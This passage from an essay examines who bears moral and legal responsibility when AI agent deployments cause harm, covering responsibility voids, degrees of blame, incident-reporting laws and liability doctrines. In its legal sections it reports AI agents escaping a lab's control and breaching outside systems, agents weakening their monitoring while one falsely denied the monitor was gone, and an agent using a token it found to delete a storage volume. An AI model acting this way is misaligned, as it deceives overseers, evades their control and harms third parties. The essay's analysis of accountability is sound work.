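The causal test must account for the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If the tax and the discount on the invoice are each large enough to send it to the manager, each team can truthfully say that its component made no difference. If that excused one team, it would excuse both, and nobody would have caused the payment. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nothing else been enough to produce it, which makes both teams causes.

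Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson thinks executives are responsible even for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

Applied carefully, these tests identify more responsible people than most organizations admit to. But Thompson concedes that everyone's faults combined can still seem small compared with the damage. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that philosophers have cited the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example. Perrow's view that people made large mistakes there is compatible with this, because people can be at fault for only part of a disaster.

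### The argument for responsibility voids

A responsibility void is a more extreme case, in which a group causes a harm and no member can fairly be held responsible at all. The argument that such voids exist has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they were capable of moral choice, their conduct helped to cause it, and they had a reasonable way of making that contribution less likely.
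2. Several people can cause a harm together although none of them meets all these conditions.
3. Only individual people can be responsible.

If all three are true, some harms that people cause have nobody responsible for them.

Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* takes the conditions in the first premise from ordinary moral thinking. For example, a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking their life is not responsible for it. Rejecting this premise and holding people responsible for whatever they cause would condemn the unlucky along with the careless.

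The example for the second premise is two friends who have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends pick different ones. Both helped cause the failure, but neither had a choice that was less likely to lead to it.

Braham and van Hees also describe two kinds of void that depend on what people believe. In a normative void, the only action that would have helped is one people consider wrong, such as voting against their honest opinion. In an epistemic void, everyone has a false but justified belief that leads them to assign the real danger a probability of zero.

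Braham and van Hees were once skeptical that voids mattered much. In a 2009 draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they called claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility too quick, and in 2011 they argued that the conditions for voids were very restrictive. In the later paper they accept that this reasoning is not very convincing outside committees. People who build an agent deployment mostly do not sit on one committee, so epistemic voids are a real possibility. If neither the finance engineer nor the purchasing engineer had reason to suspect that anyone else would change the amount field, there may have been an epistemic void in their case.

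But a standard of zero is hard to meet. IMDA and others have warned in print that agents and components can behave differently together than in separate tests. An engineer may still be justified in not thinking of a particular discount, but the person in charge of the whole workflow would find it much harder to justify believing that no harmful combination was possible. As this kind of failure becomes better known, fewer people can claim to be in an epistemic void.

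Braham and van Hees call responsibility "fragmented" when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They also prove that, under their conditions, a way of making decisions rules out both fragmentation and voids only if one person can force any outcome whatever the others do. Few organizations have or want such a dictator, so most have to accept that some patterns of decisions will produce a void or fragmented responsibility.

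In one of their examples, a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favor of Ben, a theorist. A member who voted for Alice, also a theorist, helped create the tie and so shares responsibility for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man.

The theorem does not establish how often voids occur. But it suggests that there may be no single answer to who is responsible for the incident, even when nobody escapes blame. At OpenAI, one person might be responsible for the advice on June 27, another for the missing monitors and a third for the restart. Braham and van Hees prefer this division of responsibility to a void, though they warn that it encourages people to argue about whose part was worse.

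### A committee that approves what most members reject

Voting can produce a similar puzzle. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a company should let an agent issue refunds. The company deploys the agent if a majority accepts its permissions and a majority accepts the monitoring.

| Reviewer | Are the permissions narrow enough? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Should the company deploy the agent? |
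|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes two to one, so the company deploys the agent. But only reviewer A accepts both conditions, so a direct vote on the deployment would have failed two to one.

This is the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used to argue that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives a more extreme version, with a court of three judges and three conditions, all required for a breach of contract. Each judge rejects a different condition, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so a court that decides each condition by majority vote finds the defendant liable.

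In the refund case, at least reviewer A wanted the result, so the dilemma alone does not create a responsibility void. The court case comes closer to creating one. Pettit argues that nobody is responsible for a decision that every member opposed. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have voted "no" on every condition, which would have been the best way to prevent the result.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) works out when this reply succeeds. If members may vote against their honest opinions, no void can arise as long as each condition always counts for the proposal or always counts against it. Voids become possible when the effect of one answer depends on another. In the paper's example, three experts judge a farming policy that should go ahead only if it creates no inequality and produces a surplus exactly when one is needed. All three expect it to create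 no inequality but to produce a surplus that isn't needed, so the policy is rejected. No expert had another vote that would have prevented rejection in every case where their actual vote could have, and in at least one more, so none of them is responsible by this definition.

That verdict seems odd, because the three experts agreed about every fact and could work out what the rule would do if they all voted alike. It depends on assuming that each expert knows nothing about how the others will vote. The example shows that responsibility voids are logically possible under this definition, but it is weak evidence that they are common.

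Dishonest voting is a poor solution for safety reviews. If reviewer B rejected good permissions to block the deployment, the records would contain a false finding. A better safeguard is to add an honest final vote on the whole deployment. The committee might then reject a deployment after accepting both conditions, which is inconsistent. List explains that a group that follows the majority on every connected question cannot always stay consistent. But a company can tolerate that inconsistency for a week while it finds out why B distrusts the monitoring and C distrusts the permissions.

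Most partial approvals are given outside a committee. If the security department had approved the permissions and the operations department had approved the monitoring, nobody would have drawn up the table, and perhaps nobody would have noticed that most of the experts opposed the deployment.

### Degrees of responsibility

Some analyses of failed runs measure a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), a formula from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* = 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each supporter scores 1/6. Something that is not a cause scores 0.

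In the original invoice case, the tax and discount components each score 1. If a third team had added a $400 rebate, the amount would have dropped to $9,500.

| Component | Score with tax and discount | Score with the rebate as well |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, $700 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount, $400 | 1 | ½ |
| Rebate, $400 | Not in use | ½ |

Without the tax component, the amount would be $10,200 and a director would see the invoice, so the tax component still scores 1. Without the discount, the amount would be $9,900 and the manager would still approve it. The discount becomes decisive only if the rebate is removed too, so *k* = 1 and the discount scores ½. The rebate scores ½ for the same reason.

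The purchasing team did the same thing in both cases, but its component's score halved because another team added a rebate. The score makes sense as a measure of how much the outcome depended on each part, though it would be absurd as a measure of guilt. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess how well a system tolerates faults, since a part that scores 1 can change the outcome by itself.

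### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. After the shooting, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

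Suppose the tax team thought there was a 2% chance that the discount would also apply to an invoice like this one. If it did, the tax component would score 1. If it didn't, the amount would be $10,300, the director would see the invoice, and there would be no wrong payment to be responsible for. The team's degree of blame is therefore

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

That small figure is for one invoice, but the team approved a component that would process many. If 100 such invoices arrived in a year, each with an independent 2% chance of a discount, the chance that at least one would go to the wrong approver is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The team's degree of blame for that outcome is 0.87. Someone who wants to excuse or blame the team can therefore choose whether to describe its decision as covering one invoice or a year of them. Describing it as covering a year seems fairer, because the team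 was approving a lasting change.

The result also depends on whose beliefs go into the formula. Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but high if the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if half of all large invoices carried a discount and a competent engineer would have looked this up, the tax team's figure for one invoice rises from 0.02 to 0.5. A reviewer who uses what everyone knows after the payment will get 1, a figure that reflects hindsight bias.

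The tax team could fare worse under Braham and van Hees's test, because writing the result to a separate field would have reduced the 2% risk to zero. If that was a reasonable alternative, the team is responsible for the payment, however small the risk was. The two approaches therefore differ largely on small risks that people knew of and could have avoided. To settle the question here, a reviewer has to ask how much work a separate field would have taken and whether a competent engineer would have done it.

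### What the numbers leave out

The score's most important omission is the duty of care. The manager could have stopped the payment by refusing to approve it, so the manager's approval also scores 1, although the manager made every check the job required. If the finance chief had turned down a request to test the finished workflow, and the test would have exposed the problem, that refusal would score 1 too, even though only the chief had neglected a duty. Even if both had believed the risk was 2%, the chief would be more to blame, because protecting the company's payment controls is part of a finance chief's work.

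Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, and that moral judgment needs both. The scores also depend on how the analyst describes events. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first. Suzy's throw scores ½ in a model that leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, and 1 in a model that includes it.

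*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the scores broadly match how people allocate responsibility. This is some evidence that the measure is intuitive, but people's allocations can themselves be unfair. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes into account what is normal, which brings the theory closer to ordinary judgments. Thompson similarly argues that if an oil executive neglected a duty, it can be right to name that failure as one of the main causes of a spill, even if the executive contributed less to it than the workers on the rig.

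### When nobody could predict the machine

Every program in the invoice example does what its engineers expect, so the example illustrates the problem of many hands. Matthias describes a different problem in *The responsibility gap*, one that can arise even if one person runs one machine.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. When a machine works as its manual describes, the operator controls it and is responsible for the results. When it has a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so after a while neither can predict what it will do. In one example, an office elevator that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and nobody in the building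 chose it. Matthias concludes that blaming the operator or the manufacturer would be unjust, and that society will not give up such machines.

AI agents fit the description fairly well. PocketOS could not have predicted that its agent would look for a token in an unrelated file and delete a storage volume. But Matthias is too quick to conclude that people who don't control a particular action aren't responsible for its result. People had decided what the token could do, whether a deletion was reversible and where the backups were. They could judge those decisions without predicting what the agent would do. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warnings.

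Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling an agent "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorized its use. They still think there is an accountability vacuum, because no single person controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than people can intervene, and laws and norms have not caught up. Responsibility is hard to assign for these reasons, but it does not follow that nobody is responsible.

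Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, these concern who deserves blame, who can explain to those affected what happened, whether citizens can get answers from public bodies, and whether the people who build and use a system know their duties and can carry them out. The division is useful because the gaps have different remedies. For example, OpenAI could explain who restarted its tests on July 7 and why, even if the explanation showed that this person deserved no blame.

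### The nearest human

After a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main examples include the operators at Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. Another example is the safety driver of a self-driving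 Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Elish notes that the driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, might face criminal charges.

Agent deployments create many positions in which a person takes the blame without having much control. The log shows who approved each of an agent's commands, which makes that person easy to blame. Yet most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a plainly dangerous command through. A company that knows this and still relies on one tired user's click has put that user in such a position. Amazon's "user error" explanation may be another case.

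People can also use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse too much. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. An operator who ignores a clear warning is still at fault, even if the company would have blamed them anyway. A reviewer can test for a crumple zone by comparing how much of the blame a person received with how much they could see, understand and change.

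### Blaming the organization

When no individual seems responsible, the question of who is responsible has several answers, which are compatible because they use "responsible" in different senses.

List argues that organizations, as well as individual people, can be responsible. On this view, an organization can be responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and is free to choose. Many companies meet these conditions because they have goals, procedures for weighing harms, and boards that consider alternatives.

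The condition about information matters most for partial approvals. Perhaps nobody involved in OpenAI's restart knew what staff had seen in both May and June, but the company had reasonable access to that information. It may be quite fair to judge the company by everything its staff had seen, because it decided how its teams would share what they knew, but it is unfair to judge an employee who knew only part of it the same way.

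List admits that disliking responsibility voids does not prove this view. Some harms may be nobody's responsibility, such as a stampede caused by an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians, who are not organized enough to count as an agent. List proposes licensing powerful organizations to operate only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. For a company that runs risky agents, these could include a way for one team's warning to reach another team before it decides on a restart.

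Thompson mainly objects to blaming *only* the organization, because that treats careless and careful members alike and because individual members end up bearing any penalty. Thompson also doubts that it matters much in practice whether a company is a moral agent, because a government can fine it without settling that question. List agrees that individuals remain responsible for what they knowingly did as managers, directors or designers of the organization. A company's statement that it takes full responsibility should therefore not stop anyone from asking which executives knew about the missing monitors.

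### Blaming those who designed the approvals

Thompson would look next at who designed the organization, or failed to redesign it once its defects were visible. If two teams could change a number that a financial control relied on, someone allowed that arrangement. If that person knew enough and had the authority to change it but did nothing, they can be responsible for much more harm than any single wrong approval would explain.

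This requires investigators to find out who decided what. Thompson criticizes the 9/11 Commission for deliberately avoiding individual blame. Its report used phrases like "Information was not shared", which left out who should have shared it and which job needed changing. Thompson argues that these details matter for repair as well as blame, since nobody can redesign a role without knowing what the person in it could have done.

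But organizations have many designers too. Some have left, some saw the defect but had no power to fix it, and some could have fixed it but never heard about it. Looking for the designer can therefore lead back to the problem of many hands.

### Naming an owner beforehand

For that reason, Thompson puts more weight on forward-looking responsibility. An organization names particular people to watch its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, before anything goes wrong. If they neglect this work, others will know whom to blame, even if many people caused the disaster. In an agent deployment, this would give a specific person responsibility for how the parts combine, which no one had before.

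Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two conflict, because the people who know most about an organization usually depend on it. The US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill had to promote drilling as well as regulate it, and the government later split the agency into three. A product manager who must launch an agent on time and also decide whether it is safe has a similar conflict of interest.

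An owner without real authority is set up to take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. After September 11, the United States created a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordinating the intelligence agencies. Thompson notes that the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. A company that appoints an owner for an agent deployment should be able to show that this person can delay a launch, obtain other teams' records and pay for tests. If it can't show this after an accident, the appointment is stronger evidence of the company's fault than of the owner's.

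### Harm without blame

Even a capable owner with enough authority will miss some combinations, so some harms will remain that no one deserves blame for. Matthias and List both accept this. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

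That example is easier than most agent incidents, because the loss falls on the public that paid for the mission. When PocketOS lost its data, some of the loss fell on the rental companies and their customers, who had chosen none of the risks. A deployer that profits from an agent can owe such people compensation, an explanation and a repair even if none of its staff did anything wrong. This is a judgment about who should bear a loss, and it doesn't require finding anyone guilty.

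Braham and van Hees give a practical reason for making sure that somebody is responsible for a serious harm. A responsible person has a reason to prevent it from happening again. When nobody is to blame, a duty to pay for the damage gives the company a similar reason, although a rich company may treat small payments as a routine expense.

Accepting that harm can occur without blame also gives organizations a tempting excuse. In five of the eight incidents examined earlier, at least one decision was hard to defend, so blamelessness should not be the starting assumption. A company that claims no one was at fault usually has the records, and it should have to produce them, because outsiders cannot be expected to prove that an error took place in a meeting they have never heard of. But the company can repair the damage straight away, before anyone has settled whether someone was to blame.

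## What must be reported and who is liable

Companies do not always explain an incident or pay for the damage voluntarily. The law determines whether they must report an incident to officials and who has to pay. Some liability rules let a court hold a company liable without finding that any particular employee did wrong.

### What triggers a report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

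| | Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Applies | In practice from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

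The European dates are those on which the high-risk rules take effect, because Article 73 has almost nothing to cover before then.

As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a serious incident under the EU law has to lead to actual harm: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Near misses do not count. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

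- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

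A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York at first had its own thresholds but later adopted California's definition.

### Testing the laws on the OpenAI incidents

The table applies the definitions as if all three laws had been fully in force.

| Event | Article 73 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
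|---|---|---|
| June 27 alert | No | No |
| July breach of Hugging Face | No | No |
| June breach of the Medicare website | No | Probably not |
| Agents weakening OpenAI's monitoring, disclosed in October | No | Possibly |

At the time of the June 27 alert, nobody outside OpenAI was known to have been harmed. The May sighting falls outside the laws for the same reason.

The July breach was more than a near miss, but California officials concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have applied either, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the market and the Act largely exempts testing before release.

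Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not released, so it is doubtful whether this duty covered the breach.

The October cases are the most likely to qualify, although they harmed nobody outside OpenAI. One agent falsely denied that its monitor was gone, which fits most of California's clause on deception, but OpenAI would have had to report the case only if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition can therefore cover a lie told inside a company even though it can leave out a break-in at another company.

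In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and wants California to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The breach is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary its operator set, whether or not anyone was harmed. The May sighting and the June alert would both have qualified.

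Regulators could receive more reports than they can read, depending on how a reportable event is defined. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A small office could read 80 reports. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites press reports that companies were investigating thousands of such events. Regulators could ask for a prompt report when an agent reaches someone else's system and a periodic list of all other events.

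The length of the reporting deadline also matters. A 15-day deadline counted from June 27 would have fallen on July 12, when agents were already running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, a week before the tests resumed. Even then, a report would have helped only if an official had read it and asked OpenAI what had changed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, it asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including incident reporting and independent assessment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

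Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. As Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would create a system of audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size. It would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

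Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is therefore only a proposal and creates no duties. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

People harmed by an incident may want a court to hold the company responsible, whether or not the company has to report it. Criminal courts have found this difficult when many people contributed to the harm. The best-known British example is the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, which Rasmussen used to show how savings in separate departments can combine to cause an accident.

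On March 6, 1987, the Herald of Free Enterprise left port with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was nearby but did not consider the doors his responsibility. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but he was also expected on the bridge before departure. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and under the company's orders he could assume the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem.

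Much of this looks like the partial approvals in an agent deployment, but the official inquiry found serious fault in the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, and also in management. It concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Another of the company's ships had sailed with its doors open in 1983. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had dismissed the idea, in one case with a joke.

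Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. Under English law at the time, a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind was personally guilty. The court would not add together the smaller faults of several people. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped the case against the other two.

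This rule favored large organizations. The first company convicted of manslaughter in England, in 1994, was a small activity center whose managing director was personally involved in the fatal canoe trip. In a big company, the directors are further from the work. The more a company divides up its decisions, the harder it is to find one senior person who is guilty of the whole offense.

Parliament changed the test in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organization now commits the offense if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management's part in organizing the work must be a substantial element of the breach, but jurors do not have to identify a guilty individual. They may consider the attitudes, policies and accepted practices that encouraged the failure.

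Critics regard that last condition as a remnant of the old rule, since a large company can delegate safety to people below senior management. The early convictions under the Act were mostly of small firms. The Act also covers only deaths, so it would not apply to a stolen password or a deleted database. Still, its test suits partial approvals. If a restart like the one at OpenAI on July 7 led to a death in Britain, prosecutors could focus on how the company decided on restarts, without having to prove that the person who approved this one committed a crime.

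### Adding together what employees know

American criminal law starts from a broader rule, under which a company can be guilty of a crime committed by any employee, however junior, who was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule does not cover cases in which no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank was convicted of failing to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer had withdrawn more than that by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into parts and should not escape liability by doing so.

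Under this collective knowledge doctrine, OpenAI would count as having known on July 7 everything its staff had seen in May and June, even if the person who approved the restart had heard none of it.

Critics object that this can create a guilty mind out of several innocent ones. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that courts had not really adopted such a broad rule, and that Bank of New England was weak support for it. The court in that case also cited evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a case about false claims for government money, rejected a jury instruction that would have let jurors combine pieces of innocent knowledge into fraudulent knowledge.

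The critics are right about offenses that require dishonesty, since a company doesn't lie merely because one employee says something that an employee in another department knows is false. The doctrine is more persuasive when a company has a duty to bring facts together. A bank that must report large withdrawals has to add up the checks, and a company that tests hacking agents should collect its own warnings before restarting the agents. If either fails to do this, the fault lies in how it organized the work, and calling that fault "knowledge" obscures it.

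### Negligence in organizing the work

In civil court, a company is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, and it can also be negligent itself if it fails to set up a reasonably safe way of working. To prove the company's own negligence, the person suing has to show what a careful company would have done, which may not require naming a careless employee.

An American court expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

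*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose an accounting firm runs the invoice workflow for a client. Of 100 invoices a year just above the limit, 2% carry a discount that sends them to the wrong approver, and one in 20 of those is a payment of $10,600 that a director would have refused. The expected loss is

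100 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $10,600 = $1,060 a year.

If testing the finished workflow costs $50 and would reveal the problem, the firm was negligent not to do it, even if both engineers and the manager did their jobs properly. If the test cost $2,000 a year, skipping it would have been reasonable. Judges and jurors who know about the loss will tend to overestimate its probability, *P*, so hindsight bias can lead them to find a reasonable decision negligent.

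A company can also be negligent even when it does what its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews might have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast by radio. Few tug owners supplied working radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. This rule corrects a weakness of local reasonableness, which can excuse a poor practice because every peer follows it.

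Negligence law also has gaps. Courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses if they have no contract with the company. This could rule out claims by many of those affected by the PocketOS deletion. For those who do have a contract, its terms may limit what they can recover.

### Defective products and autonomous agents

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person can claim compensation if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the defect caused the damage, without having to prove that anyone was careless.

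A family might use an agent to tidy its files and another company's service to back them up. If the agent deletes photos it classifies as duplicates, the backup service copies the deletion, as designed. A court judging whether either product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Testing the agent in isolation would therefore be a weak defense if its maker should have expected people to connect it to a backup service.

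If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. This removes much of the advantage of being one contributor among many.

Evidence is also easier to get. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. But a developer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

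The directive would not have helped most victims of the incidents in 2025 and 2026. It allows only individuals to claim compensation, which covers death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Hugging Face and PocketOS are companies, so they would need another legal basis for a claim.

California took a different approach in AB 316, which has applied since January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants can still make other arguments, including that the harm was unforeseeable, that someone else was at fault, or that nobody erred.

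A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relied on AB 316 when it sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit accuses the company of accessing Hugging Face's computers "knowingly and without permission" under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. AB 316 bars the autonomy defense, but that does not obviously establish the knowledge that the computer crime law requires, because no employee seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. A court may have to decide how far knowledge of earlier misconduct can substitute for knowledge of this attack.

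### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit, filed on November 16, is based on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on the computer crime law. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort. The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Boone reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from its risky practices.

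The state argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new vulnerabilities and sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively, yet left out safeguards during training and experiments and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, according to the state, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

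The phrase "ignored or missed" covers both staff who ignored a clear warning, and so probably erred, and staff who may never have received one. The state does not need to establish which happened at this stage. Its account also differs from OpenAI's on at least one point. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an internal alert on July 19.

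OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this argument would not be enough in a negligence case, although this suit is not one. OpenAI also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The later improvements are relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes, but they do not show that the earlier precautions were adequate.

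Bonta said at a press conference that he rejected passing the blame to machines, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). He named OpenAI as responsible, not any of its employees. A court could agree without deciding whether the on-call staff gave bad advice on June 27 or whether the restart was reasonable. For the deception claim, it would compare OpenAI's promises with its actions. For the nuisance claim, it would examine the danger the tests created and what the company knew about it.

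A victory for the state would therefore establish that a company can be liable for the way its decisions combined, but neither a victory nor a defeat would show whether each approval was right. The case is most likely to clarify individual decisions through the evidence OpenAI has to hand over, such as messages about the missing monitors. If the parties settle early, much of that evidence may never become public.

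### Whether liability improves care

The case for liability is that it makes a company pay for some of the harm it would otherwise impose on others. Without it, an executive deciding whether to delay a release for a week of tests weighs a visible cost to the company against harm that may fall on strangers. Liability also gives the company a reason to appoint someone to check how the parts work together, since a court may not accept the defense that each department looked after its own part.

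This works only up to the amount a company or its insurer can pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company gains nothing financially from preventing the part of a loss that it could never pay for.

The case against liability is that people who fear lawsuits write less down, and there is evidence of this from data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to breaches. They found that lawyers often told outside investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, because a court might later order the company to hand the document over. This reduced the company's legal risk, but the company also learned less about its own failure.

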